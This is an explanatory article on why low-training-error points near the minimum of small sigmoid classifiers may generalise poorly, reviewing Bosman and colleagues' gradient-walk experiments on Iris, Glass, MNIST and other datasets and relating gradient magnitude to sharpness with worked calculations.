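# Why low-error points near the global minimum of a small classifier may generalise poorly: gradient magnitude, sharpness and held-out error

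## Training error, held-out error, gradient and sharpness

A neural-network classifier is a formula that sorts examples into classes, such as flowers into species. Training searches for values of its adjustable numbers, the weights, that make its answers agree with a collection of examples whose classes people already know. Because the classifier is meant for examples nobody has labelled yet, people who train one measure its error both on the training examples and on held-out examples, which play no part in training. The two errors often differ, and in small networks the gap can be largest near the weights that fit the training examples best. Researchers have tried for decades to relate this gap to the shape of the training error around those weights, particularly how steeply the error rises when the weights change slightly.

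### A network with 35 weights

The Iris dataset is a convenient test case because it is small. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species, with the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. A flat boundary can separate one species from the other two, but not those two from each other.

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) used Iris as one of seven problems in *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*. Their network for it has 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 3 outputs, one per species. Each hidden unit multiplies the four measurements by weights, adds the products and a bias to get x, and outputs the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1. Each output unit does the same with the four hidden values, and the largest output decides the predicted species. Counting biases, the network has 4 × 5 weights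 leading into the hidden layer and 3 × 5 leading into the outputs, 35 in total.

Those 35 numbers determine everything the network does. Each setting of the weights is a point with 35 coordinates, and the error there is like the height of the ground. Training moves the weights downhill, towards lower error. Nobody can draw a landscape over 35 dimensions, so researchers plot slices of it by picking a centre and showing the error along one or two directions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) review this practice and try to improve it in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. A two-direction slice of the Iris landscape leaves out the other 33 directions.

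Bosman and colleagues split the flowers into a training set of 120 (80%) and a test set of 30 (20%). Training error, E_t, is the error on the training set. Held-out error, E_g, is calculated on the test set with the same formula and the same weights, and many papers call it "test error" or "validation error". The two errors form separate landscapes over the same weight space, and a training algorithm follows only the slopes of E_t.

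People mainly care about the expected error over the whole population of flowers of this kind. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines this as an integral that nobody can compute, so the held-out set is used to estimate it. With 30 held-out flowers the estimate is rough, because each flower accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. The generalisation gap is the difference E_g − E_t at the same weights. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures it as test loss minus training loss.

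### Two losses, and accuracy

"Error" needs a formula, and the usual name for such a formula is a loss. Write t for the target, which is 1 for the correct species and 0 for the other two, and o for the network's output. For one flower, with the sums running over the three outputs, the two common losses are:

squared error = Σ (t − o)²

cross-entropy = −Σ [ t log o + (1 − t) log(1 − o) ]

The error on a whole set adds these up over the flowers, and dividing by the number of flowers gives an average, without which 120 flowers and 30 flowers are not comparable. (Anyone who checks the second formula against the 2019 paper will find the signs wrong there; this is the standard form.) In the cross-entropy bracket one of the two terms always drops out. If the target is 1, the output contributes −log o, and if the target is 0, it contributes −log(1 − o). Both losses reach zero only when every output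 equals its target exactly. They differ a great deal in what they charge for a confident mistake, as a flower whose true species is the first of the three makes plain:

| Three outputs | Answer | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10, 0.20 | right | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.10 | wrong | 0.73 | 1.94 |
| 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | wrong | 1.96 | 9.22 |
| 0.001, 0.999, 0.001 | wrong | 2.00 | 13.82 |

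Squared error cannot go above 3 for one flower, because each of the three differences is at most 1. Cross-entropy has no ceiling.

Accuracy is the share of flowers that the network classifies correctly. It counts each of the last three rows of the table as one wrong answer, so error can rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose that at one point in training the network gets 28 of the 30 held-out flowers right, with outputs of 0.95 for the correct species and 0.05 for the others, and gets two wrong as in the second row. The average cross-entropy is 0.27 and the accuracy is 93.3%. Later it gets 29 right, with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, and one wrong as in the third row. Accuracy rises to 96.7%, but the average cross-entropy also rises, to 0.34, because the single confident mistake raises the total by more than the other flowers lower it.

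In real training runs, held-out cross-entropy can rise while accuracy barely changes. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) records the training of a small image classifier whose cross-entropy on the training photographs fell from 1.81 to 0.16. On held-out photographs, cross-entropy was lowest around the fourth to sixth pass through the data and then rose to 1.13, while accuracy fell only from 74.77% after the sixth pass to 73.60% after the ninth. In language models, accuracy can even improve while cross-entropy gets worse. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a model with a billion weights for 64 passes over the same text. Its held-out cross-entropy began to rise, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. These scores depend only on which option has the lowest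 loss, and the loss rose on both right and wrong options, but faster on the wrong ones.

The 2019 paper's appendix has tables of "classification errors" whose entries are in fact accuracies, so 0.99 there means 99% correct.

### Gradient, Hessian and sharpness

At any point in the landscape, the error has a slope along each of the 35 weights. The gradient is the list of these slopes, and its magnitude is the square root of the sum of their squares. The gradient points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the error falls fastest in the opposite direction. A point where all 35 slopes are zero is called a stationary point.

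Level ground can be the bottom of a bowl, the top of a hill or the middle of a mountain pass. To tell them apart one needs the second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as each weight moves. For the Iris network they fill a table of 35 rows and 35 columns, the Hessian. The Hessian has 35 eigenvalues, and each is the curvature of the error along one of 35 mutually perpendicular directions. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* has the standard test for a stationary point: if all the eigenvalues are positive it is a local minimum, if all are negative a local maximum, and if the signs are mixed a saddle point. (Bosman and colleagues swap minimum and maximum at one place in their text, and have them the right way round at another.)

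One weight is enough to see how slope and curvature fit together. Take a parabola with its lowest point at w*:

E(w) = ½ h (w − w*)²

For the parabola ½h(w − w*)², the slope at w is h(w − w*) and the curvature is h everywhere. A step of 0.1 away from w* raises the error by 0.005 when h = 1 and by 0.5 when h = 100, but the slope at w* is zero in both cases. The gradient is zero at an exact minimum of any smooth error landscape, however sharp the minimum is. A point with a large gradient therefore lies some way up a slope, not at a minimum.

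How well the gradient indicates the steepness of the valley depends on the height above the bottom. At height E, a parabola with curvature h has slope √(2hE). At a height of 0.01, the slope is 0.14 in the gentle parabola and 1.41 in the steep one, so two points with identical error can differ tenfold in gradient. With many weights, the largest curvature is at least the squared gradient magnitude divided by 2E, as long as the landscape near the minimum is roughly parabolic. A large gradient at a low error is therefore good evidence of steep walls nearby. A small gradient is ambiguous because it occurs throughout a gentle valley and also on the floor of a steep one.

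A valley here is a region of low error with higher error on its sides. Unlike a bowl, it can have a long floor, where the error climbs quickly in some directions and hardly changes in others. A valley is steep if the curvature across it is high and gentle if it is low. Bosman and colleagues call these valleys narrow and wide.

Sharpness puts a number on this. It is the rate at which the training error rises when the weights move, and the most common measure of it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the "Hessian sharpness" of *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). The reason for the choice lies in what happens to the error when the weights move by a small vector δ. In *No Free Efficiency* (2026) the change has two main parts:

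change in error ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. At an exact minimum the first part is zero, and the worst move of length ρ raises the error by about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. Away from a minimum both parts count. A point on a valley's side can thus be sensitive to small moves simply because it lies on a slope.

Some researchers prefer the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) notes that, at a minimum of the error, the largest eigenvalue is no bigger than the trace and no smaller than the trace divided by the number of weights. With 35 weights, the trace can therefore be anywhere from one to 35 times the largest eigenvalue. Cheng and colleagues also measure how much the error rises when the weights move a set distance, since curvature at a single point describes only its immediate surroundings.

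### Where the training error is lowest

A local minimum is lower than everything near it, and the global minimum is the lowest point anywhere. Networks like the Iris classifier need a looser definition, because both losses reach zero only if every output is exactly 0 or 1, and a sigmoid outputs those values only when its input is infinite. If the network can fit all 120 flowers, the training error can therefore get as close to zero as one likes, but no finite weights bring it to zero. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes how minimising cross-entropy keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1 even after every training example is classified correctly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyse such cases as losses whose lowest value lies at infinity. Researchers therefore use "global minimum" more loosely.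 Li and colleagues, for example, apply it to weight settings with zero or near-zero training loss.

There are usually many such settings. Swapping two hidden units of the Iris network, along with their weights, changes the point in weight space but not the outputs. Four hidden units can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, so any setting has 23 copies elsewhere in the landscape with the same training and held-out error. These copies are harmless, but other settings can fit the training flowers equally well and give different answers on new ones, so they can't be told apart by training error.

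*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images, with 150 others held out. Over 400 passes, the training error falls towards zero, and the network ends up classifying all 12 images correctly. The held-out error reaches its lowest value, 0.456, at pass 277 and then climbs to 0.573, with a final held-out accuracy of 72.7%. This is overfitting, meaning that the weights fit the training examples so closely that they also fit noise and other accidental features that new examples do not share. Its usual sign is training error that keeps falling while the held-out error stalls or rises.

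The weights from pass 400 have lower training error (E_t) than those from pass 277, but higher held-out error (E_g). Thousands of weight settings sampled around a minimum also rank differently by E_t than by E_g. One can measure this disagreement by counting the pairs in which the setting with the lower E_t has the higher E_g. Cheng and colleagues use a count of this type to test whether sharpness and complexity together rank networks correctly. The rankings may differ partly because the two errors are lowest at different weights, but that alone does not determine which of the points with low training error will generalise poorly.

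Points with lower training error can still have lower held-out error when the generalisation gap is large. Near the global minimum of the cross-entropy landscape for Iris, Bosman and colleagues found held-out errors about ten times the training errors. But a point with training error E_t = 0.01 and held-out error E_g = 0.1 is better on both measures than a point where both are 0.3. The two errors rank points differently only if E_g rises somewhere as E_t falls. On some of the seven problems they studied, the cross-entropy points with the worst held-out performance had low training error and a large gradient.

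## Seven small classification problems sampled around their minima

Bosman and colleagues collected the points with low training error and a large gradient using a downhill walk that never settles, rather than from the end points of ordinary training runs. They did this because the usual ways of sampling a landscape miss the region around the minimum. Points picked at random almost never have a low error. In *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that contains the same experiments, Bosman (2019) ran random walks on a network with nine weights. They averaged a squared error of about 0.45 and got no lower than about 0.2, while downhill walks reached values near zero. A real training algorithm converges on one point, by a path that depends on settings such as the learning rate, and leaves most of the surrounding region unexplored.

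### The progressive gradient walk

A walk begins at a random setting of the weights. Every step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the training error, which gives one slope per weight.
2. Keep the sign of each slope and discard its size.
3. For each weight, draw a random number between 0 and ε, the largest step allowed.
4. Move each weight by its random number, in the direction in which the error falls.

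Suppose ε is 0.02, one weight has a slope of −0.3 and another a slope of 2.0, and the random numbers are 0.013 and 0.004. The first weight goes up by 0.013. The second goes down by only 0.004, although the error is far more sensitive to it.

Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slopes shrink, so it comes to rest. This walk keeps moving every weight by ε/2 on average, even on the floor of a valley. It overshoots, the slope changes sign, and the next step moves it back. The walk therefore samples the floor and both walls, and a step of a given length lands higher up the wall in a steeper valley.

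(The sign rule printed in the paper would take the walk uphill, since it increases a weight whose slope is positive. The text describes descent, though, and the walks did reach training errors near zero.)

Bosman and colleagues started the walks from weights either between −1 and 1, which is typical of ordinary training, or between −10 and 10, which is more likely to land near good solutions. "Micro" walks took 1,000 steps of up to 1% of the width of the starting range, and "macro" walks took 100 steps of up to 10%. ε is therefore 0.02 or 0.2 for the [−1, 1] start and 0.2 or 2 for the [−10, 10] start. In both kinds of walk, a weight can travel at most 20 from the narrow start and 200 from the wide one. The walks could leave their starting range. When Bosman confined them to [−10, 10] in the thesis, they piled up at its edges.

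The seven problems all used a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. The number of walks was ten times the number of weights, for each combination of loss, start and step size:

| Problem | Task | Examples | Held out | Units (input, hidden, output) | Weights | Walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | is exactly one of two bits 1? | 4 | none | 2, 2, 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Iris | species of a flower | 150 | 30 | 4, 4, 3 | 35 | 350 |
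| Diabetes | diabetic or not | 768 | about 154 | 8, 8, 1 | 81 | 810 |
| Glass | type of glass a shard comes from | 214 | about 43 | 9, 9, 6 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Cancer | benign or malignant tumour | 699 | about 140 | 30, 10, 1 | 321 | 3,210 |
| Heart | narrowed major blood vessel or not | 920 | 184 | 32, 10, 1 | 341 | 3,410 |
| MNIST | handwritten digit, 0 to 9 | 70,000 | batches of 100 | 784, 10, 10 | 7,960 | 79,600 |

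For every problem except XOR, which has only four examples, the authors used 80% of the data as the training set and held out the other 20%. Only the training set determined where each walk went, but the authors also computed the held-out error at every step. A single micro setting on Iris gives 350,000 points, each with a training error, a held-out error, a gradient magnitude and the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

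### Reading a loss-gradient cloud

A loss-gradient cloud plots each sampled weight setting as a dot, with training error on the horizontal axis and gradient magnitude on the vertical axis. Dots on the horizontal axis have zero gradient, so they represent stationary points, and those further to the right have high error. The bottom left corner, where both values are near zero, corresponds to the neighbourhood of the global minimum.

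To separate minima from saddles, the authors split each cloud into panels by the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues: convex (all positive), concave (all negative), saddle (mixed) and singular (at least one is zero, so the error surface is flat in some direction). On XOR, whose cloud is the easiest to read, walks from the narrow start ended in four spots on the axis under both losses. All four appeared in the convex panel, so XOR has a global minimum and local minima at three higher errors. Trails of dots ran from the worst of the four to each of the others, but none joined the three better ones, so walks that reached one of those stayed there. From the wide start, squared error had six such spots and cross-entropy still had four.

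The manuscript that *Neurocomputing* accepted in 2020 still contains the swapped eigenvalue rule from the 2019 preprint by Bosman and colleagues. The swap does not seem to have affected the plots, since the XOR minima are correctly placed in the convex panel. The 2020 manuscript also gives a different cross-entropy formula from the preprint, −Σ t log o, which omits the term for targets of 0. The experiments cannot have used this formula, because a network with a single output could reduce it to zero by answering 1 for every tumour, and the Cancer networks classified about 97% of the held-out tumours correctly.

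Dots that overlap in a cloud can be far apart in weight space, so one can count from the cloud the different error levels at which minima occur, but not the minima themselves.

Under cross-entropy, the dots from the wide start approached the corner along two branches on Iris, Glass and Heart, one with low errors and high gradients and the other with higher errors and low gradients. The authors take these to be steep and gentle valleys, which is plausible because a large gradient at a low error suggests steep walls. To see which branch did better on new data, they drew close-ups of the corner and coloured each dot by its held-out error.

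### Held-out error near the minimum

**Iris.** The tenfold gap between held-out and training cross-entropy held for every dot in the close-ups (training error below 0.05), from both starts. Squared error also led to overfitting, but less. Because the gap appears throughout the neighbourhood of the minimum, on the walls as well as the floor, it does not by itself show that a high gradient is worse than a low one.

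**Diabetes.** From the narrow start, held-out error got worse under both losses as training error approached zero. The dots with the lowest held-out error had a low gradient and the highest training error in the close-up. From the wide start, dots with good and poor held-out error overlapped heavily, even at the same training error. The authors attribute this to noise in the data, but part of the overlap may come from the window they chose, which for cross-entropy runs up to a training error of 1. A network that answers 0.5 for every patient has an average cross-entropy of 0.69, so some dots in that window have a higher training error than that network.

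**Glass.** The clearest support for the steep-valley explanation comes from the wide start with micro steps. Under cross-entropy, points with a low training error and a large gradient did worse on the held-out samples than points with a higher training error and a smaller gradient. Under squared error, the points with the lowest training errors also had the lowest held-out errors. However, the cross-entropy walks ended with 90.4% of the training samples classified correctly and the squared-error walks with only 79.6%, so the squared-error networks may have avoided overfitting simply because they fitted the training data less closely. Another pair of close-ups in the preprint supports this reading. From the narrow start, where both losses reached about 94%, Bosman and colleagues found that held-out error under both losses first fell along with training error, then rose as training error neared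 zero.

On the **Cancer** problem, held-out error was high at the global minimum under both losses. Away from the minimum, low-error points from the wide start with a large gradient generalised well under squared error but poorly under cross-entropy. The cross-entropy values varied so widely that the authors used a logarithmic colour scale.

The way the held-out error moved along the walks is a second sign of trouble on Cancer. The authors count how often an error levels off during a walk, meaning that it varies less over a short window than over the whole walk. From the wide start with micro steps, the training cross-entropy levelled off exactly once in each of the 3,210 walks, while the held-out cross-entropy did so 4.1 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The authors warn that this rough count can mistake erratic movement for several levels, but either way the held-out error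 was unstable in a region where the training error was not.

**Heart.** The pattern is reversed on this problem. From the narrow start, the lowest held-out errors under both losses were at the right-hand edge of the flat region around the minimum, closest to the points with higher error and higher gradient. Moving further into the minimum reduced the training error but increased the held-out error, which the paper connects with early stopping, where training ends before the minimum. From the wide start, cross-entropy had its usual two branches, but the paper does not colour them by held-out error, so they are not evidence that the steep branch generalises worse.

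On MNIST, held-out error improved as training error approached zero under both losses, even though both had a cluster of points with low error and high gradient. That trend covers the whole descent, which begins with a network that is guessing, so almost any learning looks like improvement. Near the minimum, squared error had the better held-out values of the two losses. The Hessian for this problem's 7,960 weights has 63 million entries, too many to compute the curvature.

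Discarding every low-error point with a large gradient would have worked well with cross-entropy on Glass and Cancer. With squared error, it would have removed good points on Cancer, and on Heart the best available points were next to the high-gradient ones. A large gradient therefore did not consistently indicate poor generalisation in this study, even though the method and kind of network were the same throughout.

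### Accuracies at the end of the walks

The appendix lists average accuracies at the last step of the walks. In the thesis, Bosman correctly labels the same tables "classification accuracy". Each cell below gives the training accuracy followed by the held-out accuracy, in per cent.

| Problem and loss | [−1, 1], micro | [−1, 1], macro | [−10, 10], micro | [−10, 10], macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, squared error | 100.0 / 91.8 | 96.6 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 97.1 | 92.2 / 92.8 |
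| Iris, cross-entropy | 98.4 / 93.3 | 97.6 / 96.7 | 99.2 / 90.6 | 92.9 / 92.5 |
| Diabetes, squared error | 91.1 / 66.9 | 81.1 / 73.6 | 85.4 / 74.5 | 79.7 / 68.7 |
| Diabetes, cross-entropy | 85.5 / 73.7 | 81.2 / 74.2 | 83.5 / 69.9 | 71.9 / 66.4 |
| Glass, squared error | 94.4 / 55.7 | 79.6 / 68.4 | 79.6 / 60.5 | 71.4 / 58.6 |
| Glass, cross-entropy | 93.8 / 62.7 | 79.8 / 67.7 | 90.4 / 62.7 | 69.6 / 55.8 |
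| Cancer, squared error | 99.9 / 97.3 | 99.5 / 97.7 | 99.8 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 96.6 |
| Cancer, cross-entropy | 100.0 / 97.3 | 99.6 / 97.5 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 99.4 / 97.3 |
| Heart, squared error | 97.4 / 78.3 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 95.4 / 76.1 | 85.8 / 83.4 |
| Heart, cross-entropy | 97.9 / 77.5 | 90.6 / 82.8 | 93.5 / 80.6 | 80.1 / 74.9 |
| MNIST, squared error | 98.9 / 56.5 | 96.6 / 60.8 | 87.4 / 49.5 | 75.0 / 47.0 |
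| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.8 / 57.3 | 98.4 / 61.8 | 95.4 / 52.4 | 70.1 / 44.3 |

The narrow start gave the most consistent result in the study. In all twelve rows, the micro walks had higher training accuracy and the macro walks had higher held-out accuracy. The most extreme case was Glass under squared error, where the macro walks scored 15 points lower on the training shards and 13 points higher on the held-out ones. This supports the idea that fitting the training set as closely as possible hurts generalisation on small datasets.

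Macro steps overshoot more, and the authors note that macro walks on Iris and Glass sampled larger gradients near the minimum than micro walks did. The macro walks also ended with better held-out accuracy, which fits less well with the idea that high gradients cause poor generalisation.

The pattern disappears for walks from the wide start. Macro walks, whose steps can move a weight by 2, did worse on the training set in every row and better on the held-out set in only four of the twelve rows. Steps that long often fail to find a good fit, and a poor fit also does poorly on held-out data.

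Held-out error and accuracy can be only loosely connected. On Cancer, the cross-entropy values were spread widely enough to need a logarithmic scale, yet the held-out accuracies in the table all lie between 96.2% and 97.7%. A few confidently misclassified tumours can account for this. The two measures also disagreed on Glass, from the wide start with micro steps, where squared error looked better in the coloured clouds but cross-entropy had slightly higher held-out accuracy, 62.7% against 60.5%.

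Some of the accuracies are also less impressive than they look. According to Bosman's thesis, 65.1% of the patients in the Diabetes data do not have diabetes, so a classifier that always answers no would be right about 65% of the time. The closest fit under squared error classified 66.9% of held-out patients correctly, about three more patients than that classifier would.

### Small test sets, unmatched walks and unmeasured valleys

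The number of sampled points was huge, but there was little held-out data. On Iris, all 350 cross-entropy walks with micro steps from the narrow start ended with 28 of 30 held-out flowers classified correctly (93.3%, with a standard deviation of zero). All 350 macro walks ended on 29 of 30 under cross-entropy and 30 of 30 under squared error, so the settings differ by only one or two flowers. Agreement this perfect makes sense only if the walks in a setting shared the same 30 flowers, in which case more walks add no evidence about new flowers.

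Glass has about 43 held-out shards. If the true accuracy is 60%, accuracy measured on 43 shards has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. For the closest fits, the two losses reach 55.7% and 62.7%, a gap smaller than one standard error, though the comparison is somewhat tighter if both were tested on the same shards. The fall from 68.4% to 55.7% is larger, at five or six shards. The rarest type, tableware, has only 9 examples in the dataset, so a random fifth of the data would include about two. The standard deviations in the appendix measure variation between walks and don't include this uncertainty from the held-out set.

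The paper describes an 80/20 split and mentions no repeats with other splits. Repeating the experiment on, say, twenty random splits would have taken little compute for the smaller problems and made the differences between settings much easier to trust.

Comparing micro with macro walks does not isolate the effect of step size either, because a micro walk also takes ten times as many steps. This gives it more chances to correct its direction and to fit the quirks of the training set. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between macro walks from the narrow start and micro walks from the wide start, since both have ε = 0.2. Bosman's thesis compares them using a measure of ruggedness, which is low when the error changes smoothly along a walk. On several problems the walks from the wide start were less rugged, which Bosman takes as a sign of wider valleys, and Bosman adds that these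 walks sometimes found solutions that generalised better. In the table above, the walks from the wide start had higher held-out accuracy in only one row out of twelve, Diabetes under squared error, by 74.5% to 73.6%. The other eleven rows do not prove that wider valleys generalise worse, because the two sets of walks also differ tenfold in both number of steps and starting range.

The MNIST errors were calculated on random batches of 100 training images and 100 test images. The final training accuracy was as high as 99.8%, while the held-out accuracy was 57.3%. With a fresh batch at each step, the two accuracies would have been close, so the 42-point gap suggests that each walk fitted the same 100 images throughout. If so, this was a small problem, with 80 weights for every training image, and the result is weak evidence about networks trained on all 60,000.

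The inference from "large gradient" to "narrow valley" is the least secure step. The authors had the eigenvalues of the Hessian for every point on the six smaller problems. The size of those eigenvalues would have measured sharpness directly, but the paper reports only their signs. Its conclusion calls the two branches "hypothesised" narrow and wide valleys, then says in the next sentence that the results confirmed better generalisation in the wide ones. The coloured clouds support only the claim that, on some problems under cross-entropy, low-error points with large gradients had high held-out errors.

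The branch with low gradients and higher errors might not be a valley. Far from the origin, the inputs to a sigmoid unit become very large or very negative, its output sticks near 1 or 0, and changing its weights hardly affects the error. This is called saturation, and the paper uses it to explain the flat areas found from the wide start on Glass. A point can therefore have a small gradient because it is in a gentle valley or because some of its hidden units have saturated. A scatter plot of error against gradient does not distinguish the two, but the eigenvalues and the outputs of the hidden units would.

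Gradient sizes are not directly comparable between the two losses, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies every gradient by ten without changing the classifier's answers. Cross-entropy also inherently gives stronger gradients than squared error when a sigmoid output is confidently wrong. The weaker gradients under squared error are therefore not enough to show that its minima are less sharp in a way that affects error on new data.

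### Other architectures and activation functions

The same group then varied the network in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2019). They used one, two or three hidden layers, each of minimal width, twice that width or ten times that width, which for MNIST means 10, 20 or 100 units per layer. The hidden units were exponential linear units (ELU), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and squash negative ones towards −1. The output layer for MNIST was a softmax, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right digit. They took two walks per weight instead of ten, and again used batches of 100 images.

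This time the MNIST results fit the steep-valley hypothesis. With the narrow start and micro steps, the points split into a steep and a shallow cluster for every architecture, and the steep cluster generally had the worse held-out error. This does not refute the earlier remark that MNIST generalised better towards the minimum, because the activation function, the output layer and the loss had all changed, and neither study measured the size of the curvature on MNIST.

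As the layers became wider, the two clusters overlapped more and finally merged. As layers were added, more of the points fell in the steep cluster, until the shallow one vanished. In the macro walks from the wide start, going from 10 to 100 units raised the training accuracy from 61% to 87% with one hidden layer, and from 15% to 91% with three. Extra depth without extra width generally lowered both training and held-out accuracy. The deep, thin networks had steeper clusters and worse held-out results, but they were also harder to fit, so valleys aren't needed to explain their poor results on new digits.

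On XOR, wider layers reduced the number of error levels at which the walks got stuck, from four with 2 hidden units to three with 4 and two with 20. With 20 units, neither level was a local minimum. At a given width, adding layers did not change the number of levels, but each added layer made the gradients about ten times larger. The code and the results for other problems are public.

Bosman also replaced the sigmoid hidden units with three alternatives: tanh, which outputs values between −1 and 1, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, and ELU. The accuracy tables in the thesis allow a test of the regular pattern from the narrow start, in which macro walks always fitted the training set less closely and always did better on held-out data. With three activation functions and six problems there are eighteen comparisons. Macro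 walks had the better held-out accuracy in seven of them, micro walks in ten, and one was a tie to within 0.01 percentage points. On Glass, where the effect had been biggest, the accuracies were as follows, again with training before held-out:

| Hidden units | [−1, 1], micro | [−1, 1], macro |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, squared error | 94.4 / 55.7 | 79.6 / 68.4 |
| Sigmoid, cross-entropy | 93.8 / 62.7 | 79.8 / 67.7 |
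| Tanh | 92.4 / 68.0 | 78.8 / 63.4 |
| ReLU | 91.1 / 69.0 | 77.7 / 67.1 |
| ELU | 89.1 / 69.5 | 73.2 / 70.2 |

With tanh, the walks that fitted 92.4% of the training shards scored almost five points higher on held-out shards than the walks that fitted 78.8%. The choice of split of the 214 shards could account for a good part of that difference, as it could for the sigmoid results. The spread across tanh walks was larger than the difference, at 5.0 points with micro steps and 6.7 with macro steps. Still, a close fit to a small training set did not reliably lead to the collapse that the sigmoid networks had on Glass, even though the dataset, step sizes and number of hidden units were the same.

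## A steep valley and a gentle one, computed by hand

Bosman and colleagues took large gradients at low error as a sign of steep valleys, but they reported only the signs of the curvatures, not their sizes. Half of that inference follows from school calculus, for any smooth landscape, not just parabolas.

### From gradient to curvature

Take a point with training error E and gradient magnitude g, and suppose that the curvature is nowhere above some number β. Now move a distance s straight downhill. The slope lowers the error by gs, and the curvature gives back at most ½βs²:

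new error ≤ E − gs + ½βs²

The right-hand side is smallest for a step of length s = g/β, where it equals E − g²/(2β). Neither squared error nor cross-entropy can fall below zero, so E − g²/(2β) can't either, and therefore

g² ≤ 2βE

Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove the same lemma with the same step, using the lowest value of the function in place of zero. The lemma implies that the curvature reaches at least g²/(2E) somewhere along a straight downhill line of length 2E/g. If it stayed below g²/(2E) along the whole line, the error at the end would be negative, which is impossible. The curvature therefore reaches at least 100 within a distance of 0.02 from a point with E = 0.02 and g = 2. For a point with the same error and g = 0.2, the lemma guarantees only a curvature of at least 1 within a distance of 0.2.

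A loss-gradient cloud therefore also gives information about curvature. For any β, one can draw the curve g = √(2βE) across it, and every point above the curve has a curvature greater than β nearby. This doesn't require computing the Hessian. Avoiding that computation would have helped on MNIST, where the Hessian was too large.

The proof requires a smooth landscape, which sigmoid networks have but ReLU networks lack because of their kinks. Optimisation researchers call functions that obey the inequality "self-bounded", and *New Perspectives on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) defines the term to include some functions with kinks. *Descending Everest, Part II* (2026) allows the curvature to grow with the gradient by adding a term proportional to E, but only for convex functions, and a neural network's error is generally not convex.

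A small gradient does not imply a gentle valley. The gradient is always zero at the minimum, however steep the walls, and it can also be small elsewhere in a steep valley. Consider a valley over two weights, with curvature 100 across it and 1 along its floor. A point 0.02 up the wall has error E = 0.02 and gradient magnitude g = 2. A point 0.2 along the floor has the same error, but its gradient is 0.2, the same as in a gentle bowl with curvature 1 in every direction. In a parabolic valley, g²/(2E) is an average of the curvatures, weighted by each direction's share of the error. It equals the largest curvature only if all the error comes from the steepest direction. A small gradient does not even guarantee a low error, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns. So the high-gradient branches in the 2019 clouds have steep ground near them, while the ground near the low-gradient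 branches could be steep or gentle.

### Moving the valley sideways

Steepness is harmless if the held-out landscape is the same as the training landscape. The usual argument for why steepness hurts assumes that the two have the same shape but that one is shifted slightly sideways. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) formalises this as the "random shift assumption", which it says earlier papers had used informally, and tests it on ResNet-110, a 110-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Along one direction through the trained weights, the training and test curves differed by up to 0.223 once their minima were set to the same height. Sliding one curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest difference to 0.0335. The paper reports similar matches for other directions, networks and datasets.

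For a single weight, let δ be the distance from the training minimum, Δ the shift and λ the curvature:

E_t = ½λδ²

E_g = ½λ(δ − Δ)²

Multiplying out the second line gives E_g = E_t − λδΔ + ½λΔ². Since λδ is the slope at the point, the middle term has size gΔ. Two points at the same height on opposite walls have the same training error and gradient magnitude, but the middle term lowers held-out error at one and raises it at the other, so their held-out errors differ by 2gΔ. The gradient magnitude times the shift therefore determines how misleading a ranking by training error can be.

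Here are the numbers for a shift of 0.05:

| Valley | Point | E_t | g | E_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, λ = 100 | wall nearer the held-out minimum (δ = 0.02) | 0.02 | 2 | 0.045 |
| Steep, λ = 100 | opposite wall (δ = −0.02) | 0.02 | 2 | 0.245 |
| Steep, λ = 100 | floor | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Gentle, λ = 1 | wall nearer the held-out minimum (δ = 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.011 |
| Gentle, λ = 1 | opposite wall (δ = −0.2) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.031 |
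| Gentle, λ = 1 | floor | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The floor of the steep valley fits the training data perfectly, but its held-out error is four times that of the worse of the two wall points in the gentle valley. Every point in the gentle valley with a training error up to about 0.10, on either side of its floor, has a lower held-out error than the steep floor.

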